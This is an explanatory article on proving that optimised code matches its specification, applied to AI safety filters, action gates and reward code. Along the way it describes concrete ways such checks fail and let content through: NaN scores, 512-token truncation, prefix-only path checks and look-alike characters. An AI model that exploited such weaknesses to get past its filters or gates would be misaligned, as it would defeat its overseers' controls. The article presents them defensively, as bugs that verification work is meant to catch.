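# Proving that optimised code matches its specification, and what this can certify in AI safety components

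## What does it mean for optimised code to match a specification?

Formal equivalence verification means proving mathematically that two programs give the same result on every allowed input. One program, usually short, slow and easy to read, serves as the *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do. Engineers write it either as a formula in logic or as a simple reference program. The other is the *implementation*, the code that runs, usually after programmers or compilers have reworked it for speed. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since at least the 1970s.

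The method matters for AI safety because an AI system's safety depends partly on the software around the model. Filters screen messages, monitors check what a model writes, action gates allow or block an AI agent's proposed actions, and reward-handling code passes scores to the training process. These programs are *safety components*. Their owners want them to run fast, but optimising a program can change its behaviour on inputs that nobody tested. Many safety components also contain a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from trained weights rather than written rules and which usually has no specification to match.

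### The basic statement

A function that averages two whole numbers and rounds down has the specification S(a, b) = ⌊(a + b)/2⌋, in ordinary arithmetic with no limit on size. A processor that stores each number in 64 bits can hold only values from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and larger sums wrap around, starting again from 0. The obvious implementation, which adds and then halves, therefore fails at a = b = 2^63, because the sum wraps to 0 and the code returns 0 instead of 2^63. An input like this, on which the implementation and specification disagree, is called a *counterexample*.

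The programmer can respond by narrowing the claim. A *precondition* P is a condition that every input must meet before the claim applies, and under the precondition a + b < 2^64 the obvious code is correct. Or the programmer can change the code to

I(a, b) = (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)

where AND keeps the bits that both numbers have, XOR keeps the bits that only one of them has, and ">> 1" halves by shifting every bit one place. This version needs no precondition. Either way the claim has the same form:

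for all x satisfying P(x), I(x) = S(x).

Here x is the whole input, in this case the pair (a, b). If the statement holds for two programs, they are *equivalent* on the inputs that satisfy P.

Logicians usually state facts about one program as a Hoare triple, made up of a precondition, the program, and a postcondition that holds afterwards. *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (2021) describes how researchers extend the triple to a pair of programs. *Relational Verification via Invariant-Guided Synchronization* (2019) gives a small example with two differently written programs that each add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The precondition is that both receive the same n, and the postcondition is that both return the same value.

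One choice in defining "the same result" is what to compare. In *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* (about 2001), Zuck, Pnueli and Leviathan have the verifier name a set of observable variables, typically the program's printed output and, if wanted, its calls to selected outside procedures. Everything else may differ. Running time must be excluded because the purpose of optimising is to change it.

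The other choice concerns programs that never finish. Zhou, Heath and Harris (2017), in *Completely Automated Equivalence Proofs*, use *partial* equivalence, which requires the results to agree only when both programs finish. Zuck and colleagues' definition of a correct translation likewise considers only the runs of the new program that end, so a program that hangs on every input counts as a correct translation of any program. If a filter does not return a result in time, the surrounding system may let the message through, so anyone who relies on such a proof for a filter also needs a separate proof that the code terminates.

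Some specifications allow more than one correct output. For example, a specification may require alerts to be listed in order of severity but leave the order of ties open. The suitable relation is then *refinement*, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. If S(x) now stands for the set of allowed results, the claim becomes I(x) ∈ S(x) for all x satisfying P(x). Refinement is weaker than equivalence because the implementation need not show every allowed behaviour. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman chose refinement as their meaning of "correct implementation" and argued that the relation should be as liberal as possible while preserving the essential features of the system.

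### Rewriting for speed

A filter runs on every message, so a wasted instruction adds expense and delay each time. The savings from optimisation can be large even in tiny programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Heuristically Optimized Code*, Samet (1978) cut the inner loop of a list-reversal routine by hand from 10 machine instructions to 4, mostly by keeping values in registers instead of saving them to memory and fetching them back. In one attempt that looked just as good, an instruction meant to store the rest of the list in a temporary location followed a pointer and overwrote the list itself, wiping out an element. Samet's proof system caught the mistake.

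Optimised code often passes through states that the original never reaches. Zuck and colleagues give a loop that computes the factorial of n = 4 and, on every pass, also sets j to 2 × n. Since j is 8 every time, a compiler can set it once, before the loop, and remove n. Both versions end with a factorial of 24 and j equal to 8, but before the first pass only the optimised version has set j. A proof of equivalence therefore has to state at which points the two programs should agree and on which variables.

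The same paper reports a compiler error that a comparison of final results would have missed. The source program adds a number to each of 100 array elements. The experimental compiler Trimaran *unrolled* the loop, so that one pass handled three elements, and moved the memory reads to the start of the pass. Since 100 is not a multiple of 3, the last pass reads beyond the end of the array before it checks whether to stop. The sums are all correct, but if the array lies at the end of memory, the extra read can crash the program. Zuck and colleagues found the error because they had also required every memory access to stay in range.

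### What tests cannot cover

The usual way to check a rewrite is *differential testing*, which runs both programs on sampled inputs and compares the outputs. It is easy to run and finds many bugs, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^19 years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe. A filter that accepts 1,000-byte messages has 2^8000 possible inputs of that length.

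Random tests are more likely to find a bug if it affects more inputs. The obvious averaging code fails on about half of all pairs, so a few random tests expose it. But if a rewrite fails only when a and b are equal, a random pair triggers the bug with probability 2^−64, and a trillion random tests have about one chance in 18 million of finding it. Testers add special cases by hand (equal values, zero, the largest number), which helps if they guess which inputs trigger the bug. The problem is worse for safety components, because random tests estimate how often code fails on inputs like the sampled ones, while an attacker can search for a rare failing input and send it repeatedly.

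### Why there is no universal checker

No tool can take any two programs and decide whether they are equivalent. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, described each program by the set of numbers it outputs. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's set has that property. Being equal to a given program's output set is one such property.

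No program can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. Let S be a program that returns 0 on every input. For any program A and input i, we can build a program T that runs A on i, ignores the result, and returns 0. T is equivalent to S exactly when A finishes on i. A universal equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any program halts on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Partial equivalence, which ignores termination, is also undecidable, because if T returns 1 instead of 0, it is partially equivalent to S exactly when A never finishes on i.

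Rice's paper also contains the stronger result that no method can eventually answer "yes" for exactly the programs with the same output set as S, even if it may run forever on all others. So any general prover that never wrongly answers "equal" will miss some equal pairs, however long it runs.

None of this rules out a proof for a particular pair, and Rice remarked that there would be "special methods for particular functions". The averaging code is an example. A bit position counts twice in the sum if both a and b have a 1 there, and once if only one of them does, so a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving and rounding down gives the fast formula, and since an average never exceeds the larger of its two numbers, the result always fits in 64 bits. This argument covers all 2^128 inputs without running the code on any of them. Symbolic execution (running a program on variables in place of values)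 and SMT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true) automate much of this reasoning.

Real pairs of programs are also far from arbitrary. Much safety code works on inputs of limited size and runs loops with a known bound, so equivalence is decidable in principle, at least by checking every input, though that would take impractically long. An optimised program is also normally derived from its specification, so the two share structure that a proof can use. Samet relied on this shared structure and got round the general impossibility with a narrower definition of equivalence. Under his definition, two programs are equivalent only if they make the same tests and perform the same computations, apart from certain valid rearrangements, so his method cannot prove two different sorting algorithms equal. Later tools work on programs that resemble each other less. Zhou and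 colleagues applied theirs to hundreds of pairs of solutions that students had submitted to online programming sites, and report that earlier techniques could not verify most of these pairs.

### Checking each translation instead of the translator

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, do most optimisation. Pnueli and colleagues argued that proving a compiler always correct is extremely complex, and that even a minor revision to the compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages improvement. They proposed *translation validation* instead. After each run of the compiler, a separate tool tries to prove that the run's output correctly implements its source. If it succeeds, it writes out a proof, and a second program, simple enough for a person to inspect, checks that proof. If it fails, it produces a counterexample.

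Their 1998 paper applied the idea to translations into C from Signal, a language for control systems that react continuously to their surroundings. According to Zuck and colleagues, a tool from that line of work verified translations of about 10,000 lines of source code in about 10 minutes, but it handled only programs with a single outer loop and few kinds of optimisation. Zuck and colleagues extended the method to compilers that reorder and restructure loops. For instance, when a compiler swaps an inner and an outer loop, the validator must prove that any two steps whose order changes do not depend on each other.

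The name "translation validation" dates from 1998, but the idea is older. Samet built a system of this kind at Stanford and described it in *Automatically Proving the Correctness of Translations Involving Optimized Code* (1975). In *Translation Validation for Compilation Verification* (2021), Kasampalis credits Samet with first proposing the idea and Pnueli and colleagues with reformulating it. Samet also stressed that the proof concerns only the two programs, so it makes no difference whether a compiler or a person wrote the optimised one, though the later focus on compilers tends to obscure this.

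Validators reject some correct code, as one would expect from Rice's result. Kasampalis tested his validator on one stage of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, with functions from a standard benchmark. It proved 4,331 of 4,732 supported translations correct. The other 401 were left unproved, but they are not necessarily wrong. For a safety component, rejecting correct code is better than accepting incorrect code, since the owner can keep the slow version wherever a proof is missing.

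### One message through a learned filter

Suppose a user asks a chat system "how do I pick a lock", with the last word in full-width letters, the wide forms of the Latin alphabet that occur in East Asian text. A typical learned filter begins with text preparation, which turns such variants into ordinary letters. An exact specification exists: the Unicode standard fixes the normalised form of every string. (It leaves a Cyrillic "о" as it is, so a perfect implementation still lets some disguises through.)

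A tokeniser then cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. The common byte-pair method starts from single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in the order set by a table. The table comes from statistics on a body of text, but once it is fixed, a short, slow program defines the correct output for every string. Production tokenisers use caches and more sophisticated data structures to compute the same numbers faster, so this stage is well suited to an equivalence proof.

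Numerical *kernels* are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU or similar chip. Their specification is mathematically exact, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Fast kernels add numbers in a different order from slow ones, so the specification has to set either the order of the additions or the permitted error.

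The kernels combine the message with the filter's weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training. A specification can require that the loaded weights be exactly the ones the developer approved, but no specification exists for what the weights ought to be. The score has the same problem. A simple formula may turn the last number the network computes into a value between 0 and 1, and code can match that formula, but nobody has a formula for whether a question about locks is harmful.

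The steps after the score can be specified exactly. The threshold is a single comparison, for example "block if the score is above 0.9". If an earlier division of zero by zero has made the score the special value "not a number", that comparison is false and the message passes, so a good specification covers this case. The final action (block, log or deliver) and the data flow around the filter are ordinary code. For the data flow, one would want a proof that the text delivered is the text scored. A filter that reads only the first 512 tokens of a message violates that property if the model receives the whole message.

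An *action gate* does not need a learned component. Suppose an agent may write files only inside the folder /work. The specification is to resolve the requested path completely, including every ".." that moves up a folder, and then check that the result is inside /work. An optimisation that compares only the first five characters would also accept "/workshop/plan" and "/work/../etc/passwd". The rule is exact, but people must still judge whether it forbids the right things.

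In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the code that handles these rewards has an exact specification. It must match each score to the correct attempt, and it often must compute the total reward from step t onward as G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a fixed discount between 0 and 1. The specification can also require *noninterference*, meaning that changing a forbidden input never changes the output. For example, a model's private notes should not affect a score that is meant to depend only on its final answer. A grader that compares an answer with a stored number can also be fully specified, but a learned reward model has the same gap as the filter's weights.

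## How can a machine prove two programs equal on every input?

Automatic methods usually turn both programs into formulas and search for an input on which the results differ. A small filter shows how this works. Two classifiers each give a message a score, and the specification is to block the message unless both scores, s1 and s2, are below 0.5. A programmer rewrites the rule so that the code keeps the higher score and compares it with the threshold once:

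1. m = s1
2. if s2 > m, set m = s2
3. block if m ≥ 0.5

With two scores the rewrite saves almost nothing, but with hundreds it can help, because many processors have fast instructions for finding a maximum.

### Running the filter on variables

Since *symbolic execution* works on variables, it cannot settle an "if" whose outcome depends on the input. The tool follows both branches instead and records what must be true of the input on each. These requirements together form the *path condition*. The optimised filter has two paths:

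| Path condition | Value of m | Code blocks when |
|---|---|---|
| s2 > s1 | s2 | s2 ≥ 0.5 |
| not (s2 > s1) | s1 | s1 ≥ 0.5 |

The specification blocks when "s1 < 0.5 and s2 < 0.5" is false. If S stands for that blocking condition, the question "is there an input on which the two differ?" becomes the formula

(s2 > s1 and (s2 ≥ 0.5) ≠ S) or (not (s2 > s1) and (s1 ≥ 0.5) ≠ S)

where "≠" means that one side is true and the other false. Any pair of scores that makes the formula true is a counterexample. If there is no such pair, the programs are equivalent.

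If the scores are real numbers, no input makes the two programs disagree. Suppose s2 > s1. If s2 is at least 0.5, both programs block the message. If s2 is below 0.5, so is s1, and both programs allow it. On the other path, s2 ≤ s1, and the same argument works with the scores swapped.

Processors, however, use floating-point numbers, which include the value NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison of NaN using <, >, ≤ or ≥ is false. If s1 = 0.2 and s2 = NaN, the specification blocks the message because s2 < 0.5 is false. In the optimised code, s2 > m is also false, so m stays at 0.2 and the message passes. The argument for real numbers fails here because it relies on "not (s2 > s1)" being equivalent to "s2 ≤ s1", but when s2 is NaN, both s2 > s1 and s2 ≤ s1 are false.

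A NaN in the other score is worse. If s1 is NaN and s2 is 0.9, m stays NaN, the final comparison is false, and the code allows a message that one classifier scored at 0.9.

One repair is to add a precondition that neither score is NaN. The proof then succeeds, because all other floating-point values follow the usual order. But someone must now show that the code computing the scores never produces NaN.

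The other repair is to replace the last line with "allow only if m < 0.5 and s2 is not NaN". The simpler test "block unless m < 0.5" catches a NaN in s1, which stays in m, but it still allows s1 = 0.2 and s2 = NaN because m is 0.2. If the programmer runs the query again after each change, it will expose a failed repair immediately.

### How a solver answers the query

The letters in *SMT solver* stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver divides the work between a part for pure logic and parts for theories such as arithmetic. In the logic part, each comparison is just a statement that may be true or false. Over the real numbers the filter needs only three:

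- A: s2 > s1
- B: s1 < 0.5
- C: s2 < 0.5

Only two of the eight combinations of true and false make the programs disagree. If A and C are true and B is false, s1 is at least 0.5 and s2 is both higher than s1 and below 0.5. If B is true and A and C are false, s1 is below 0.5 and s2 is both no higher than s1 and at least 0.5. The arithmetic part of the solver rejects both combinations as contradictory, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the programs equivalent.

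In floating point, "s1 ≥ 0.5" is no longer the exact opposite of "s1 < 0.5", so the formula needs more than three statements. B can also be true while A and C are false, because s2 can be NaN, and the solver returns this case as its counterexample.

For numbers of fixed size, solvers often reduce the whole problem to bits, which is called *bit-blasting*. A 32-bit score becomes 32 true-or-false variables: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. NaN is any pattern with all exponent bits set to 1 and at least one fraction bit set to 1. Each comparison becomes a circuit of "and", "or" and "not". The filter's formula has 64 input variables, and a SAT solver, a program for formulas of pure logic, looks for a setting of the variables that makes it true. The solver sets a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a rule that excludes every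 setting containing the values that caused it. One such rule can exclude billions of inputs, so the solver can cover all 2^64 without trying them one by one.

Multiplication and division are much harder for this method, because their circuits are large and the bits hide the algebra that would make a problem easy for a person. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (x / y) × y ≤ x, which is clearly true whenever y is not zero, since the division rounds down. Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an SMT-based checker for compiler optimisations, had not finished checking the 32-bit version after two hours. An algebraic proof, which a language model wrote and the proof assistant Lean checked, took 339 seconds.

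It is hard to predict when a solver will get stuck. In the same experiments, Alive2 proved each of 15 easier optimisations in under a second, but it proved only 5 of 15 that Liao and colleagues had picked as difficult, even with two hours for each. More time often helps little. When Lopes and colleagues raised the solver's time limit from one minute to five, the number of proofs grew by less than 5%.

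A solver can prove two programs equal without a definition of every function they call. *Proving Program Equivalence with SAW*, by the software company Galois, describes how the company checked the HMAC code in Amazon's s2n library. HMAC calls a hash function several times to compute a tag that reveals whether someone has altered a message. Galois declared the hash routines *uninterpreted functions*, so the solver assumed only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The proof covers the code that passes data to and from the hash, but not the hash itself. An engineer can treat a learned classifier the same way and prove facts about the code around it without a specification for the classifier.

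Galois also planted a bug to test its tool, SAW. The faulty code changed a message only if its tenth byte had one particular value, which happens in one case out of 256, and SAW found a counterexample in about 20 seconds. Testing 1,000 random messages would trigger this bug with a probability of 98%, so Galois exaggerates when it calls such a bug almost impossible to catch by testing alone. But random tests would practically never trigger a bug that requires eight bytes to have particular values, and a solver can find it in much the same way as the one-byte bug.

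### Keeping the number of paths down

Every "if" can double the number of paths. A filter that applies 30 independent rules, each with its own "if", has 2^30 paths, or about a billion, which is too many to follow one at a time.

SAW can use the solver to check at each branch whether both directions are still possible, and drop any that is not. This helps if the rules overlap. For example, a message that has already failed the test "longer than 100 characters" can't pass the test "longer than 200 characters". If both directions are always possible, the checks only add to the running time.

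Alive2 merges paths instead of following them separately. After the "if" in the two-score filter, it would write m as a conditional expression, "s2 if s2 > s1, otherwise s1". Thirty rules produce one formula with about 30 such expressions. The formula still covers the billion combinations, but the solver can often exclude large groups of them together.

Restricting the kind of program can avoid much of the problem. In *Practical Formal Verification for MLIR Programs*, Tucker, Pouchet and colleagues (2026) combine symbolic execution with ordinary execution for a subset of MLIR, a framework for building compilers. For these programs, checking time grows only in proportion to the number of operations executed. They report checking two AMD toolchains and MLIR's standard optimiser on hundreds of benchmark variants.

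### Loops

A loop has a separate path for every possible number of passes. Suppose the filter receives n scores instead of two. The code sets m to the first score, then goes through the others and replaces m whenever it finds a higher one.

*Bounded unrolling* copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times and checks the loop-free code that results. Alive2 leaves out every input that would need more passes. Lopes and colleagues advise using at least two copies, even for optimisations that do not touch loops. If a compiler has packed 32 passes into one, the checker needs 64 copies of the original body to cover two passes of the new loop. More copies make the formulas larger. In tests by Lopes and colleagues, fewer proofs succeeded as the number of copies rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory.

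Induction covers any number of passes. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. If no score is NaN, a suitable invariant for the filter is "m is a number, and m is below 0.5 exactly when every score read so far is below 0.5". The proof has three parts:

- **Start.** The code has read one score and m equals it, so the invariant holds.
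- **Step.** Suppose the invariant holds and the loop reads another score, s. The new m is the higher of the old m and s, so it is below 0.5 exactly when both of them are. This is the two-score claim again, with the old m as s1 and s as s2.
- **End.** The code blocks if m ≥ 0.5. For a number, this means that m is not below 0.5, so by the invariant at least one score is not below 0.5 either, and the specification also blocks.

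None of the three parts contains a loop, so a solver can check each with an ordinary query. The last part fails if the invariant omits the words "m is a number". The solver then returns the counterexample m = NaN, a state that the loop never reaches but the rest of the invariant allows. Much of the work in proofs like this is strengthening the invariant until it excludes such states.

Liao and colleagues give an example with a less obvious invariant. The original code divides n by a, rounding down, and then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction. It starts with x = ⌊n/a⌋ and q = 0. As long as x ≥ b, it subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q, and at the end it returns q. The optimised code has no loop and returns ⌊n/(a × b)⌋. The invariant is

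q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋.

At the start q is 0 and x is ⌊n/a⌋, so the invariant follows from the identity ⌊⌊n/a⌋/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋. Each pass raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so q + ⌊x/b⌋ stays the same. When x drops below b, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. For example, with n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 33. After three passes q is 3 and x is 21, and 3 + ⌊21/4⌋ = 8 = ⌊100/12⌋. The precondition is that a × b is not zero and fits in 64 bits. If a and b are both 1, the loop can run 2^64 − 1 times, so no feasible amount of unrolling would cover it.

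No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, since such an algorithm would make equivalence decidable. Invariants come from programmers, heuristics and now language models, as in the work of Liao and colleagues. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the checker still tests all three parts.

### Running two programs in step

If both programs contain loops, *relational reasoning* is often far easier than working out an exact formula for each result and comparing the formulas. It runs the programs in step and tracks only how their states correspond.

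Suppose two programs go through a list and add up h(v) for every fourth value v, where h is some long calculation. The slow program computes the position 4 × i afresh on each pass. The fast one keeps the position in a variable p and adds 4 to it. The relation between their states is that p = 4 × i and that the two totals are equal. A *relational program logic* is a set of proof rules for such pairs, and its basic rule for loops asks for three things:

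- the relation holds at the start;
- whenever it holds, either both loops continue or both stop;
- one pass of each loop preserves it.

If all three are true, the relation also holds when the loops end, so the totals match. Both programs read the same v on each pass and add the same h(v), so h can remain an uninterpreted function. Proving each program correct separately would require a formula for the total, including everything h does. Engineers can also prove noninterference by running a program in step with a copy of itself, on inputs that differ only in a forbidden part.

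After many optimisations, the two programs no longer match step by step. If a compiler unrolls a loop threefold, their states match only after every third pass of the original loop. Kasampalis therefore relates two programs only at chosen points and ignores the states in between. His tool, Keq, takes the language definitions as inputs, so the two programs can be in different languages. In the LLVM stage that selects machine instructions, hints from the compiler helped identify the matching points. For register allocation, which assigns a program's variables to the processor's small set of registers, a separate algorithm computed the points without such hints. Keq then validated 4,574 of 4,732 functions.

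### Rewriting one program into the other

A proof can also be a chain of small changes that leads from one program to the other, each using a rule that someone has already proved. For the two-score filter over real numbers, two rules are enough:

- "a < c and b < c" is the same as "max(a, b) < c"
- "not (x < c)" is the same as "x ≥ c"

The first rewrite rule turns "block unless both scores are below 0.5" into "block unless the maximum is below 0.5", and the second turns that into "block if the maximum is at least 0.5". Neither rule holds for every input if a score can be NaN and the maximum is computed as in the optimised code. A rewriting tool for floating-point code must therefore reject them or attach a precondition to each.

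Compilers have used rewrite rules that fail on some inputs. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM regrouped ((a + b) + c) + d as (a + c) + (b + d) for 8-bit signed numbers but kept the flag that marks each addition as never overflowing. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, every intermediate result in the original order lies between −128 and 127, as the flag requires. In the new order, a + c is 200, which overflows despite the flag. The fix was to drop the flag when regrouping.

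The order of the rules also matters, because a useful step may first make the program longer. *Equality saturation* avoids choosing an order by storing every form the rules can reach in one compact structure. It then checks whether both programs appear there. Lopes and colleagues point out that the LLVM tools based on this method can prove only equivalence, not refinement.

Programmers can use rewriting to produce fast code and its proof together. In *OptiTrust*, Bertholon, Charguéraud and colleagues describe an earlier language for array computations, ATL, in which each rewrite rule is a theorem in the Rocq proof assistant. Their own tool starts from a slow program that already has a proof and updates the loop invariants along with the code at every step. This saves a lot of work, since highly optimised code is typically more than ten times as long as the simple version and needs much more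 intricate invariants. A checker then verifies the final program against the original specification, so a faulty transformation cannot get wrong code accepted. They used the tool to reproduce an optimised matrix multiplication from TVM, a compiler for machine learning, and a blur routine from the graphics library OpenCV.

### Alive2: checking a compiler's output

Alive2 is a translation validator for LLVM that requires no changes to the compiler. It translates the versions of a function from before and after optimisation into formulas, then uses an SMT solver to check that the optimised version refines the original. It checks refinement rather than equivalence because, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change what code means in ways the language permits.

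These permitted changes mostly involve *undefined behaviour*, operations for which the language sets no result. After a division by zero, an LLVM program may do anything at all. A milder form is *poison*, the result of an addition that overflows despite a flag promising that it won't. Poison spreads through later calculations much as NaN does, and a program that uses it to decide a branch may again do anything. Leaving aside some further cases, an optimised function is correct if the following holds for every input:

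- where the original may do anything, so may the optimised function;
- where the original returns poison, the optimised function may return any value, but must not trigger undefined behaviour of the first kind;
- everywhere else it returns the same value as the original and triggers no undefined behaviour.

For example, LLVM may replace x + 1 > x with "true" if the addition has the no-overflow flag. The two differ only for the largest x, where the original gives poison. This is a loose standard for a safety filter, because if the source code divides by zero on some message, the optimised filter may let that message through and still count as correct. The proof is useful only with a separate check that the source has no undefined behaviour.

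Alive2 breaks the question into smaller queries. It first checks whether the preconditions can ever be true, because any claim holds if they can't. It then compares undefined behaviour, return values and finally memory.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite, whose tests rarely fail, and detected 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by publication. In compiled applications, most violations came from LLVM replacing "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". The two agree on ordinary values, but if x is false and y is poison, the original gives false and the replacement gives poison.

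Alive2 settles many fewer cases in large programs. In the database engine SQLite, which has 141,000 lines of code, optimisation changed about 12,200 functions or versions of functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 violations. Another 2,202 checks ran out of time or memory, and 7,543 cases used features that the tool did not support in 2021. Alive2 is designed to avoid false alarms, so it does not report a bug when a possible counterexample depends on a feature that it models only roughly. The owner of a safety component should therefore treat a change as unproved unless Alive2 explicitly proves it correct.

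### CompCert: proving the compiler itself

A translation validator has to succeed again on each new program. A *verified compiler* comes with a single proof that covers every program it compiles. Researchers published the first proof of this kind in 1967, for a compiler of arithmetic expressions. CompCert, which Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), extends the idea to a large part of the C language. Its main theorem is:

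If CompCert compiles source program S into machine-level program C without reporting an error, then C runs with the same behaviour as S, provided that behaviour involves no undefined operation.

A program's behaviour includes whether it ends and the full sequence of its inputs and outputs. CompCert may refuse to compile a program, and Leroy notes that a compiler that refused every program would also satisfy the theorem. Ordinary testing can show whether CompCert accepts enough programs to be useful.

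The compiler Leroy described in 2009 has 14 passes. Each has its own correctness proof, and these combine into one proof for the whole chain. The proofs usually show that every step of the original program matches one or more steps of the translated program, and that a relation between the two programs' states still holds afterwards. For register allocation, Leroy requires a variable and its assigned register to have the same value only if the program may still read that variable. Requiring them to match at all times would be too strict, because two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once.

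Finding a good assignment of registers takes a complicated search, which Leroy left to an unverified program. A small verified checker then confirms that variables in use together never share a register, and compilation stops if the check fails. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This can save much effort, since checking an answer is often much simpler than finding it.

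Even so, the development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq), 76% of which were the correctness proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12% slower than the output of the standard compiler GCC at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code.

There is good evidence that the guarantee holds in practice. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random programs, had run for about six years of processor time on the development version of CompCert by early 2011 without finding any wrongly compiled code, according to a statement from the Csmith team quoted in lecture slides from the Hasp Project. The team had found such errors in every other compiler it tested. The CompCert project reports that in March 2026 the compiler passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft,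 and that critical avionics software could for the first time earn certification credit from using a compiler.

However, CompCert would not have caught the error in the two-score filter. If a programmer writes the optimised version in C, CompCert translates it faithfully, so the machine code lets the message with the NaN through too. To catch the error, someone first has to prove that the hand-optimised source matches its specification.

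### How the methods compare

| Method | What people must supply | Size of program | What success proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT query on code without loops | Specification and preconditions | Usually one function; multiplication and division can defeat it | Every input of the chosen size |
| Bounded unrolling, as in Alive2 | The same, and a bound | One function at a time, with many timeouts in large programs | Every input that stays within the bound |
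| Invariants and relational proofs | An invariant or relation, unless a tool finds it | Usually one function or one pair | Every input and any number of passes |
| Rewriting | Proved rules, and often the order in which to apply them | Any program the rules can reach | Every input for which the rules hold |
| Verified compiler, as in CompCert | Years of proof work, done once | Whole programs in the supported language | Machine code matches source code, for every program compiled |

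For a short filter without loops, an SMT query is the obvious first choice, because it takes little effort and a failure usually comes with a concrete input to examine. Invariants are worth the extra work if the input can be of any length. A verified compiler then extends the result to machine code. The methods also differ in what must be trusted. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in their solver, Z3, that could make it return wrong answers, while Lean and Rocq recheck each finished proof with a small core program.

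Bounded results are easy to overrate because a bounded check can miss errors that appear only beyond its bound. Suppose the filter for n scores stores n in an 8-bit variable. It works for up to 255 scores, but at 256 the variable wraps round to 0 and the code may skip the loop. A check that unrolls the loop 64 times doesn't find this error. Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs and it missed seven. It missed one because the loop had to run about 65,000 times before the error appeared. It missed five others because it made a simplifying assumption about how function calls change memory, and a larger bound would not have fixed that.

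A proof can also be limited to a particular number size or input length. A proof for 32-bit values does not cover the 64-bit version, and SAW's HMAC proofs hold only for the message and key sizes that Galois ran. One of those checks used ten message lengths between 0 and 1,000 bytes. A bounded proof is complete only if the surrounding code enforces the bound. If a system rejects every message longer than 1,000 bytes, separate proofs for each length from 0 to 1,000 cover every message the verified code can receive. Without that limit, the proof needs induction over the length.

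## How well has this worked on optimised code in use today?

Proving optimised code correct has worked best in cryptography. A web server runs cryptographic code on every message, so programmers tune it heavily, often in *assembly language*, where each line stands for one processor instruction. Published standards specify the correct output to the last bit. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have proved parts of their cryptographic code correct. Results have been more mixed for compilers, which optimise other programs.

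### Amazon's AWS-LC library

AWS-LC is Amazon's general-purpose cryptographic library, written in a mix of C and assembly. It began as a copy of Google's BoringSSL, which descends from OpenSSL. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese and colleagues) reports proofs for two of its algorithms as they stood in January 2021: AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and detects tampering, and SHA-384, which computes a 384-bit fingerprint of a message. The proofs also applied to BoringSSL, which contained identical code for both. Nobody had written this code with proofs in mind, and the team made it a rule not to change it, because any change to mature cryptographic code brings risks.

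The team wrote the specification in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms whose descriptions also run as programs. One line defines Sigma0, a step of SHA-384 that mixes the bits of a 64-bit number x:

S0(x) = (x >>> 28) XOR (x >>> 34) XOR (x >>> 39)

Here ">>> 28" moves every bit 28 places to the right, and bits that fall off the right end re-enter on the left. The specifications of both algorithms take 435 lines, and another 168 lines describe how the functions receive and return data in memory.

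SAW, the Galois tool that checked the HMAC code in s2n, first uses symbolic execution to turn code into a formula called a *term*, then compares the term with a specification. SAW already had a model of what each instruction does for the C parts, but the team had to build one for the x86 assembly. The first step succeeds only if the code never reads or writes memory it should not touch, so completing it proves memory safety.

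Whole algorithms are too large to execute symbolically in one go, so SAW starts with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved one of these functions equal to its Cryptol specification, it substitutes the specification wherever other code calls the function. This keeps the terms manageable, even for the functions that outside programs call.

In the second stage, a solver tries to prove that the code's term equals the specification's term. Solvers had managed this mostly on their own for simpler algorithms such as HMAC, but they got stuck on AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. The assembly for Sigma0 shows the difficulty:

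1. t = x >>> 5
2. t = t XOR x
3. t = t >>> 6
4. t = t XOR x
5. t = t >>> 28

The first copy of x moves 5 + 6 + 28 = 39 places, the second moves 6 + 28 = 34, and the third moves 28, so the result is S0(x). The code needs only one working register besides x. In the real program, dozens of lines from other parts of SHA-384 come between these five, presumably to keep the processor busy.

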